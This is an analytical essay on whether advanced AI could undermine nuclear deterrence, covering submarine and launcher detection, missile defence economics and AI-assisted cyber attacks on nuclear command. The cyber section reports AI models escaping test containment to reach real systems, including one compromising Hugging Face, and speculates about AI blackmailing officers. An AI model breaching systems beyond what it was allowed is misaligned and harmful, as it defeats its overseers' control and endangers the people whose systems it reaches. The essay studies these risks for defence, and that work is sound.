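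AI helps because people could never study all the images in time. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that pattern recognition across satellite images and intercepted signals is making it possible to target hidden weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) agreed that machine learning could in principle help to find launchers, but stressed that an attacker attempting a disarming strike has to track them in real time until the weapons arrive. A launcher could travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of a long-range missile.

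An attacker could avoid this problem by striking without warning, while the launchers were still in their peacetime garrisons. If Russia or China had already sent them out, Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still locate most of them, leaving missile defence to stop missiles fired from the rest. But he accepts that tunnels and decoys would be relatively quick to build.

The main precedent favours the defender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers in open desert. The US Air Force's own survey of the war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single one, as opposed to decoys and other vehicles. Today's sensors are far better, but hiding has improved too. Chinese state media reported in 2009 that the country's missile forces had dug about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels. Satellite images may show a launcher entering a tunnel,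 but not which exit it will use or whether the next vehicle to come out is a decoy.

Decoys can also exploit faults in the AI that analyzes the images. Horowitz and colleagues warned that carefully altered data can make an image-recognition program misidentify an object with high confidence, and that no fix was known in 2019. An attacker can make deception harder by comparing data from several kinds of sensor, since a wooden truck may look real in a photograph but not on radar.

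### How soon, and what rivals could do

No published evidence shows that any state can reliably locate modern American missile submarines in the open ocean, or is close to doing so. Russian and Chinese submarines are more exposed because their ports lie near American allies, but finding all of them during a war would still be slow and uncertain. A country with only one submarine at sea, as Britain may have at times, is much less protected because a single successful pursuit could remove its whole deterrent. Mobile launchers are likely to become vulnerable sooner than submarines. By the mid-2030s, an attacker could plausibly find most of a large country's dispersed launchers, at least until the country improved its tunnels and decoys.

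Forecasts in calendar years may mislead us if AI speeds up research. The Australian team's 2020 assessment allowed for about 30 years of progress. If research went ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose, the same progress would take about three years, plus the time to build and place the sensors. But research into hiding would speed up too, and no amount of research would make seawater transparent to radar. The greatest uncertainty is whether AI would find a trace of submarines that nobody now knows how to detect from a distance. Stefanick considers American submarines "essentially invulnerable" today but urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics so that it doesn't miss such a discovery.

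A copied detection system would help some states more than others. Stefanick expects sensors and software to improve in parallel on both sides, but the United States can also use allied territory near Russian and Chinese ports. Russia and China have no comparable territory near American ports, so they would have to search a much larger area even with a perfect copy of American software.

Countering the hunt looks easier, especially near home. A state can fill its bastions with its own sensors and wait for the hunter to come within range. If, on a given day, those sensors are three times as likely to detect the hunter as the hunter is to detect the missile submarine, the defender will make the first detection about three times out of four. It can then bring in ships and aircraft. If a hunter is already following the submarine, the captain can lead it past the defender's sensors, a tactic that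 Cold War analysts called "delousing". In the open ocean, the United States could use jamming and decoys against a rival's sensor network while the rival was still building it.

The simplest way to protect mobile launchers is to send them out of their garrisons, but doing so is risky. A government that doubted the safety of its launchers would want to move them early in a crisis. The satellites that raised those doubts would also show its rival the launchers leaving, and the rival might conclude that an attack was coming.

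## What cost studies and tests show about missile defence

The better an attacker's missile defence, the more launchers and submarines its first strike could miss while still leaving it able to defend against retaliation. A perfect defence would give its owner an even greater advantage, because the owner could ignore a rival's missiles without attacking them first.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on ballistic missile defence since 1957. The panel concludes that no system developed so far has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles.

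### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. It has not yet released its warheads, so a single hit can stop all of them. But an interceptor based on land or at sea must usually be launched within about 500 kilometres of the point where it would hit the missile. The defence would therefore need interceptors in orbit to reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

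The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, in the midcourse phase. Interceptors have time to travel far, so one or two bases can cover a continent. However, space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defence has to work out which objects are warheads or shoot at all of them.

In the last minute of flight, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and the air strips away light decoys about ten seconds before impact. That leaves so little time that each battery of interceptors can protect only one city or military base. In the 1960s the United States designed a system of this kind, Nike-X, but some large cities would have needed several batteries each. Its much smaller successor, Safeguard, protected only missile silos. It became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to end its funding the same year.

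### Why the missiles have usually won on cost

Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to find a way to stop a full Soviet attack. Researchers studied lasers, particle beams and, from 1987, a plan called Brilliant Pebbles for 10,000 small interceptors in orbit. The government later reduced the plan to a defence against limited attacks, and cancelled it in 1993. According to Pimpale, the Soviet Union responded to American missile defence work by greatly expanding its stock of warheads and designing missiles with shorter boost phases.

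Replies like these usually cost less than the defence. The United States has paid about $70 million for each of its current ground-based interceptors and plans to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. Four interceptors cost about $280 million, while the American Physical Society estimates that an extra long-range missile costs about $20 million. The defender's cost disadvantage is much greater if the missile carries several warheads and some decoy balloons.

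Interceptors in orbit, which nobody has yet deployed, would cost even more relative to the missiles they are meant to stop. The Society estimates that a constellation able to engage ten simple missiles fired together would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. That is $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile engaged, or 500 to 900 times the missile's price.

Russia and China are already responding to American plans. Russia has announced glide vehicles that manoeuvre on their way to the target and a missile that can carry many warheads and decoys. The US Department of Defense reports that China justifies its work on similar devices as necessary to defeat missile defences. However, Pimpale notes that Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three glide vehicles, so a state that switches to glide vehicles can fire far fewer weapons.

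### How the American system has done in tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now protects the continental United States from long-range missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle", which steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision.

Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. The first number is right, but the second is uncertain because it comes from only 20 tests since 1999, of which 11 succeeded. Even if the tests had been a fair sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. The interceptors also carry three types of kill vehicle with different records.

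The tests also did not represent wartime conditions well. According to the Society, the Pentagon has consistently rated them low in realism, and only two used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the organisers picked a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

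In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged that computer models of the system were still not good enough to calculate its effectiveness. It later said that the complete system had shown it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Neither statement supports using 55 per cent as the chance of hitting a Russian or Chinese warhead.

Success in regional wars is weak evidence too. Aschenbrenner's figure of 99 per cent comes from the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024. The Society points out that about 200 of Iran's weapons were drones and cruise missiles, which are much easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles. About half of the 120 ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. These ballistic missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

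### What 55 per cent would mean against 100 warheads

If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting its warhead and the interceptors fail independently, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. Four interceptors would therefore stop a warhead about 96 per cent of the time. Pimpale traces President Trump's 2017 claim of a 97 per cent success rate to this kind of calculation.

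The result is much worse against 100 warheads, slightly more than a full American missile submarine carries. Firing four shots at each would take 400 interceptors and let about four warheads through on average. The chance of stopping all 100 is about 1.5 per cent, which is the unrounded chance of stopping one warhead (about 0.96) multiplied by itself 100 times.

| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors needed | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance of stopping all 100 | Cost at $70 million each |
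|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 4.1 | 1.5% | $28 billion |
| 7 | 700 | 0.4 | 69% | $49 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 97% | $70 billion |

A superpower could afford even the interceptors in the last row of the table. However, the calculation looks so favourable because it leaves out decoys and faults shared by all interceptors. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, firing ten shots at every object would take 10,000 interceptors and cost $700 billion. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a flaw made every interceptor miss, the chance of stopping every warhead could not exceed 90 per cent, however many interceptors were fired.

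A whole arsenal is much harder to stop than one submarine's missiles. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on its land-based and submarine missiles. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would take about 6,400 interceptors, and about 65 warheads would still get through. Pimpale therefore considers a defence against an intact arsenal implausible and asks only whether a defence could stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike.

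He thinks improved ground-based interceptors could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. AI would help cut the price of an interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and each would carry tens of small kill vehicles. The arithmetic supports this estimate, since ten shots at each of the 320 warheads would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all and would take 3,200 kill vehicles, or 160 interceptors carrying 20 each. But the calculation again assumes that the kill vehicles can recognise the warheads and don't share a fault.

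### How many interceptors in orbit, and at what price

Interceptors in orbit avoid most of the decoy problem by hitting missiles in their boost phase. But each interceptor circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it, so nearly all of them are out of range when a missile takes off. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors the United States would need for at least one to be in range of every missile fired from North Korea.

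| Missiles fired together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed if people have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with liquid fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 with liquid fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 with solid fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 with solid fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Defending against solid-fuel missiles takes more interceptors because these missiles burn for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for liquid-fuel ones. The figures assume that no interceptor fails, and the defence they describe would leave Alaska and some northern cities unprotected.

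Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, mainly to stop missiles from a submarine that the first strike missed. At 3,600 interceptors for each solid-fuel missile, the constellation could take one shot at each of 27 missiles fired together. Defending against a submarine with 16 missiles would require about 58,000 interceptors, or 115,000 for two shots at each missile. His number is therefore reasonable for one submarine but too small for several firing from the same area. The comparison is rough because a defence against submarines in the Arctic would need different orbits from one against North Korea.

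His price is much more doubtful. He estimates $20 billion in all, half for launching the interceptors and half for building them at a guessed $100,000 each. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, estimated the price of a complete national system, including interceptors in orbit, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's system would have 7,800 interceptors, at an average of $22 million each, to engage ten missiles at once. They would fall out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would have to buy about 30,000 over 20 years.

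The next table applies four unit costs to Pimpale's constellation. The Starlink row combines the Society's figure of about $3 million a tonne for building and launching commercial internet satellites with Pimpale's assumption that an interceptor weighs a tonne.

| Source of the unit cost | Cost of one interceptor in orbit | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | $200,000 | $20 billion |
| Starlink satellites | $3 million | $300 billion |
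| CBO | $22 million | $2.2 trillion |
| American Physical Society | $20–33 million | $2–3.3 trillion |

Cheaper rockets can't close the gap, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of CBO's cost for the orbital layer. The hardware would have to become about 200 times cheaper, but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware in general only about ten times cheaper, which would reduce CBO's figure to about $220 billion. His guess of $100,000 per interceptor relies partly on a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, which nobody ever built in quantity. That estimate equals $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money.

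The Starlink row is more encouraging for him, because a superpower could pay $300 billion over five years and a commercial company has already reached that cost per tonne without advanced AI. But the Society warns that cheap commercial satellites are often less reliable and that no Pentagon programme has yet achieved such savings on a whole system. An interceptor also needs powerful engines and sensors that an internet satellite doesn't.

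Pimpale's $20 billion figure doesn't include replacements either. If each interceptor lasts five years, 20,000 would fall out of orbit every year. He expects construction to take three to five years, so the oldest would begin to fail around the time the last were launched.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build a national missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. He put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) treats the system's space-based interceptors as a revival of an old idea.

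Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* gives the Pentagon's latest figure as about $185 billion over ten years. CBO's $1.2 trillion covers 20 years and a hypothetical system, because the Pentagon has not published its plans, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Orbital interceptors account for about 60 per cent of CBO's total, and without them the cost would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). Even CBO's full system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

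The orbital part may never get beyond prototypes. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion and wants to demonstrate an interceptor by 2028. But General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in the spring of 2026 that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reports that the programme had committed nearly all of its available money by August. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that Guetlein warned the effort would probably end if Congress did not approve more money.

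Golden Dome's stated aim also seems modest for a system its supporters call a shield. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against small attacks and against attempts to kill the country's leaders. Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which supports the programme, argues that missile defence deters attacks and gives leaders more time and options in a crisis. A limited defence might do both, but it would not let the United States ignore Russian retaliation.

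Experts still disagree about less ambitious systems too. Lamb and Grego, the physicists who led the Society's study, reject the whole programme in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with an earlier version of the study, according to *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats*, a news story reposted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

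### What AI could and could not change

AI could probably help most with design and software. Engineers designed the current kill vehicles in the 1990s, and the Missile Defense Agency has made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix them. It cancelled the latest redesign in 2019 after technical problems arose and the cost tripled. Better simulations and faster engineering might have prevented some of these problems. AI could also improve guidance and assign thousands of interceptors to targets within seconds.

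A space-based missile defence would cost less if a computer decided when to fire. By the Society's figures, removing the 30 seconds allowed for human judgement cuts the constellation of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles by more than half. But the computer might mistake a harmless space launch for an attack and fire interceptors over another nuclear power's territory.

Telling warheads from decoys is harder. Objects appear to a current kill vehicle's sensor only as points of light until the last few seconds, and no program can recover details that the sensor didn't record. AI could combine readings from many sensors and help build new ones. Pimpale's preferred method is to hit each object with a laser pulse, which would deflect a light decoy slightly but a heavy warhead hardly at all. This needs much less power than destroying a missile, which the Society does not expect lasers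 to do within 15 years. But nobody has such a system working in orbit, and a rival could use its own AI to design better decoys.

Advanced AI can't lengthen a missile's boost phase, hold a satellite above one spot, or arrange a realistic test against an enemy's full range of countermeasures. The silos that house ground-based interceptors cost about $21 million each, and Pimpale expects AI to save little on them because building them takes manual labour. He also doubts that AI would easily master the practical know-how of mass production. His constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes and need 1,000 launches of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes, or about four a week for five years.

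### Would other ways of delivering a bomb remain?

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence would not end nuclear deterrence, because a bomb doesn't have to arrive on a missile. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them by sea.

Russia says it has built a weapon, Poseidon, for the sea route. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and can cross an ocean without a crew. A submarine could carry it, or Russia could hide it on the seabed in advance. Fearon writes that Russia's interest in such weapons seems to stem partly from American missile defences and America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty that limited them.

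Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat facing an attacker. Outsiders have not confirmed that it works, and it can hit only coastal targets. He expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines that carry it. Sonar near major ports could detect any remaining Poseidons. They are supposed to travel at up to 100 knots, which he thinks is slow enough for ordinary torpedoes to intercept them.

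His reply is persuasive about a few torpedoes launched from known submarines, but less so if Russia has already placed them on the seabed. He assumes that an attacker able to find missile submarines could also find Poseidon, but the evidence that anyone will soon be able to find missile submarines in the open ocean is poor. Even if Poseidon can hit only coastal targets, those include many of America's largest cities.

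Smuggling is a less dependable threat than Fearon suggests. To deter an attack, a government would have to let its rival know that the bombs were there, which would start a search and perhaps a war. It would also have to trust agents abroad with nuclear weapons for years. Still, even unattractive alternatives can deter an attack if they leave the attacking state's leader unsure that its cities would survive.

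### Prospects for a working shield

A defence that could stop a large, intact arsenal looks unachievable for the foreseeable future. The Society doubts that the United States will have a reliable defence against even ten North Korean missiles by about 2040. Its forecast assumes ordinary progress in engineering, so very capable AI might make some improvements arrive sooner. Russia would still be able to add warheads and decoys more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors.

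Stopping a few dozen warheads after a first strike is more plausible. If AI made interceptors much cheaper in the early 2030s, a large system would be finished in the second half of that decade, based on Pimpale's construction time of three to five years. The owner might have the money by then, but would still have no good way to find out whether the system could recognise real warheads.

The superpower that was behind could try to build its own constellation of interceptors if it had enough factories and rockets. This would protect it from the leader's missiles and so remove much of the leader's advantage. But the interceptors could also destroy satellites, so each side would have reason to fear that the other would shoot down its constellation first.

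Countering a shield would be easier than copying it, and rivals could start early because nobody can hide 1,000 rocket launches. They could build more missiles, develop weapons like Poseidon, or attack the first interceptors before the constellation was large enough to work. CBO points out that Russia and China could overwhelm its imagined system with their current forces, but might enlarge them anyway to be safe. A state that started building a shield but failed to finish it could therefore face more warheads than before.

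## What AI tests and real incidents show about cyber attacks on nuclear command

A state that couldn't find its rival's submarines or stop their missiles might still escape retaliation if it could keep the launch order from reaching their crews. AI-assisted cyber attack is the main candidate for doing this. Unlike most other candidates, it already exists in part, since several AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help.

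The wonder weapon that Mitre described to the Senate is a non-nuclear version of the idea, a cyber attack that the victim could not answer with one of its own. He called it a "splendid first cyber strike", after a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the victim nothing to fire back with. He asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of people.

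Even this version would be hard to achieve. A rival's hackers can work from ordinary computers almost anywhere and may already have hidden software in the attacker's networks, so the attacker would have to both disable those computers and find that software. The nuclear version has fewer targets, but states protect them much better, and an attacker that failed could lose its cities.

### What the best models can do

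In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. When experts tested Astra, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system with strong defences, and produced working attacks on both.

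The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores come from OpenAI and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning publicly known flaws into working attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| A newer version, with 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026 | 39% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym: another test of developing attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
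| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code | 88% | 55.9% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates Astra's ability. OpenAI built a newer version of the test because it was concerned that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. Astra succeeded less than half the time on that version, though more than three times as often as Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

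Breaking into a whole network takes many steps in the right order. The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no way in planted by its designers for the models to find.

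The institute spent five months on the Zero Energy cyber test and expected it to last much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than three months later. At the lower price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 such break-ins.

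Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse harmful requests. This matters when judging the threat from criminals, but a state with its own model could switch the safeguards off too.

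AI is improving so fast that such results can be out of date within months. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year, and models released that spring did better still.

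Removing dangerous material from training seems to slow this progress only a little. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which no company wants to remove.

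### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders can use the same models. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were repaired. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

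By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation. It helped the defenders that they had found the flaws first and could send the same fix to millions of websites.

This case is encouraging evidence about ordinary crime but weaker evidence about war, because five days is a short time and a state preparing an attack would use a flaw quietly against a few chosen targets. It also doesn't show how many flaws attackers have found first, since they don't announce them.

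Wider figures from the autumn are similarly mixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none used new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

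Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* judges that the strongest models had so far mainly helped defenders, probably because companies restricted who could use them. A government with its own model would not face that restriction. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more for now because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can let an AI try many things and ignore the failures, but a defender who lets an AI alter a working system might break it. Few officers would take that risk with a nuclear command network.

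### Why nuclear command is harder to attack than a website

Anyone on the internet can reach a website, but states can "air-gap" nuclear command, meaning they can isolate it from other networks, as Fearon recommends in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. An AI can't send messages to a computer it has no connection to, however many flaws that computer has.

The age and variety of military systems also help protect them. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks, a storage medium from the 1970s, in a system that passes messages to American nuclear forces. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2013 that the command system's age was in some ways an advantage, because parts of it ran over dedicated point-to-point wires. The PHP flaws were dangerous because so many websites ran the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in one old military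 system may have to find a different flaw to attack the next.

States also keep several ways to send a launch order. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut off control centres in Wyoming from 50 American nuclear missiles for most of an hour, but officials said backup systems could still have launched them. The United States also has aircraft that can transmit to submerged submarines. Russia has Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders even if an attack has destroyed the leadership. Each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the British state has been destroyed, so its crew could act without receiving a message.

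Backups make a complete success much less likely. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts at Zero Energy are consistent with a true success rate of 78 per cent. If a launch order could travel over four independent networks, each as easy to attack as Zero Energy, an attacker with that success rate would block all four only 37 per cent of the time. The attacker's odds would be much better if all four networks relied on the same equipment or software, since a single flaw might then let the attacker disable them all.

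An attacker would also struggle to find out whether its plan would work. It could practise on a copy of the rival's system, but the copy would be only as accurate as its spies' information. Testing the real system could reveal the plan and start the war early.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this kind of uncertainty about effects has helped keep cyber operations from achieving broad, lasting results, along with secrecy rules that complicate attackers' work and a shortage of experts. He expects AI to increase the strategic potential of cyber attacks, mainly by relieving that shortage. For an attack on nuclear command, however, the difficulty of predicting effects matters most, because the attacking general needs to know whether the launch order has been stopped.

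Weisiger expects new military AI to have blind spots, which add to this uncertainty. A defender could exploit them by building a false command network for the attacker's AI to find, much as the researcher in the PHP case set out decoy servers. The attacker might then report complete success after hitting only decoys.

### Where isolation could fail

Even an isolated network needs people, spare parts and new software from outside. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, but a malicious program known as Stuxnet got in and destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet shows that a determined state can get malicious software into an isolated network. But its makers could let the centrifuges fail over many months, whereas an attack on nuclear command would have to work on every communication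 channel at a chosen moment.

AI companies have had trouble containing their own models. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. One of OpenAI's tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and isolated its networks more strictly. These were research systems rather than military ones, but they had openings even though their owners understood AI as well as anyone.

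Insiders are a harder problem, since even Fearon has no answer to an AI that could blackmail them. Nuclear forces already require several people to approve each step, which would help against unauthorised launches. But blocking a launch is easier than causing one, because if two officers must both act, bribing or blackmailing either is enough to stop the order at that post. Each extra check against accidental launch therefore gives an attacker another place to interfere. States can reduce this danger with several posts that can each pass on the order independently.

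Modernisation may weaken some of the older protections. The United States is replacing Cold War parts of its command system with digital equipment, which tends to have more connections and suppliers and to share more software with other systems. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that military testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. AI also reduces the protection that obscure software provides. Astra's 88 per cent on SRE-Bench suggests that an attacker who obtained a copy of an unfamiliar program could often use AI to work out what it does.

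New equipment can also be safer if its designers plan for attackers with AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cyber security of nuclear command, although using AI in nuclear operations is a low priority overall. Defenders have one clear advantage, because their AI can search the real system for flaws with the full source code and for as long as they like, while an attacker's AI has to work from whatever spies can steal.

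### How long the order would have to stay blocked

An attacker targeting missiles in silos might need to block the launch order only for the half-hour or so that its warheads were in flight. Mobile launchers that had already left their garrisons would take longer to find and destroy.

Submarines are much harder to deal with, because finding them could take about six months even on Stefanick's assumptions, which favour the hunters. The attacker would have to keep them out of contact throughout, while the victim's surviving technicians could restore computers from clean copies, replace damaged equipment or set up a new transmitter. A cyber attack might delay retaliation by hours or days, but to delay it for longer the attacker would have to physically damage transmitters and command posts.

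China may be more vulnerable than Russia or the United States to a short interruption of its nuclear command, because its forces would first need orders to load stored warheads onto their missiles. A one-day delay could leave many of those missiles unarmed when an attack arrived.

An attacker can also lose access before a war begins. Defenders repair flaws once they know about them, and a routine update can close a way in by accident. If each secret way into a network had a 5 per cent chance of closing every month, it would have a 54 per cent chance of staying open for a year, and four independent ones would have only about a 9 per cent chance of all staying open. A state could use AI to keep finding replacements, but it would have to check repeatedly that they worked, and each check would risk discovery. Using the access in a small crisis would reveal it and probably make it unusable in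 a larger one.

### Where an attack might work, and how rivals could respond

Cyber attack is the closest to being usable of the candidates that would need AI to invent something new. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. A state with a clear lead could plausibly cause severe disruption to a rival's civilian networks before 2030. That would give it temporary, subnuclear dominance, since the victim would repair its systems and could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

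Partial interference with nuclear command is also plausible by then, especially against a small nuclear state with few channels for launch orders. No public evidence suggests that any state can block every launch order of a large nuclear power, or that better AI will make this reliable by a particular date. The main obstacles are that orders can travel through independent channels, attackers have no realistic way to test such an attack, and finding submarines takes time. More skill at finding software flaws would not remove these obstacles. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because governments keep their weaknesses and successes in this field secret.

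Rivals could copy the underlying AI quickly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments expect China to match the cyber abilities of the leading American models in just under a year, if it hasn't already. In 2025, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro freely available on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Espionage could shorten the delay further.

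The ability to carry out cyber attacks is also spreading beyond states. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an uplift trial, which compares how people do at a task with and without help from AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people, and the benefit from AI was too small to distinguish from chance. By April 2026, AI agents could do much more of the work themselves, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many attacks no longer required special expertise.

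However, copying a model would not give a rival the access the leader had already gained. If a state used a one-year lead to hide software in its rival's military networks, it might keep that advantage until the rival found the software. The rival would need to search its own systems as soon as it had a comparable model, and replace any equipment it could no longer trust.

A government needs little advanced technology to counter an attack on nuclear command. It can add separate radio links, keep trained couriers, store clean copies of its software and put sealed orders on its submarines. It could also authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital. Advance authorisation would defeat even a perfect cyber attack, but it would be dangerous in peacetime. A commander who lost contact through an ordinary hardware fault, like the one in Wyoming in 2010, might conclude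 that a war had begun.

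## What trials and past state programmes show about biological weapons

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, or poisons that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. Most of the debate about AI and biology is about whether AI would make such attacks easier. But even much easier attacks might not help any state dominate its rivals. States have had more than a century to find a military use for disease, and their record is the best evidence on whether biological weapons could give one of them a decisive advantage.

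### Why states built these weapons and rarely used them

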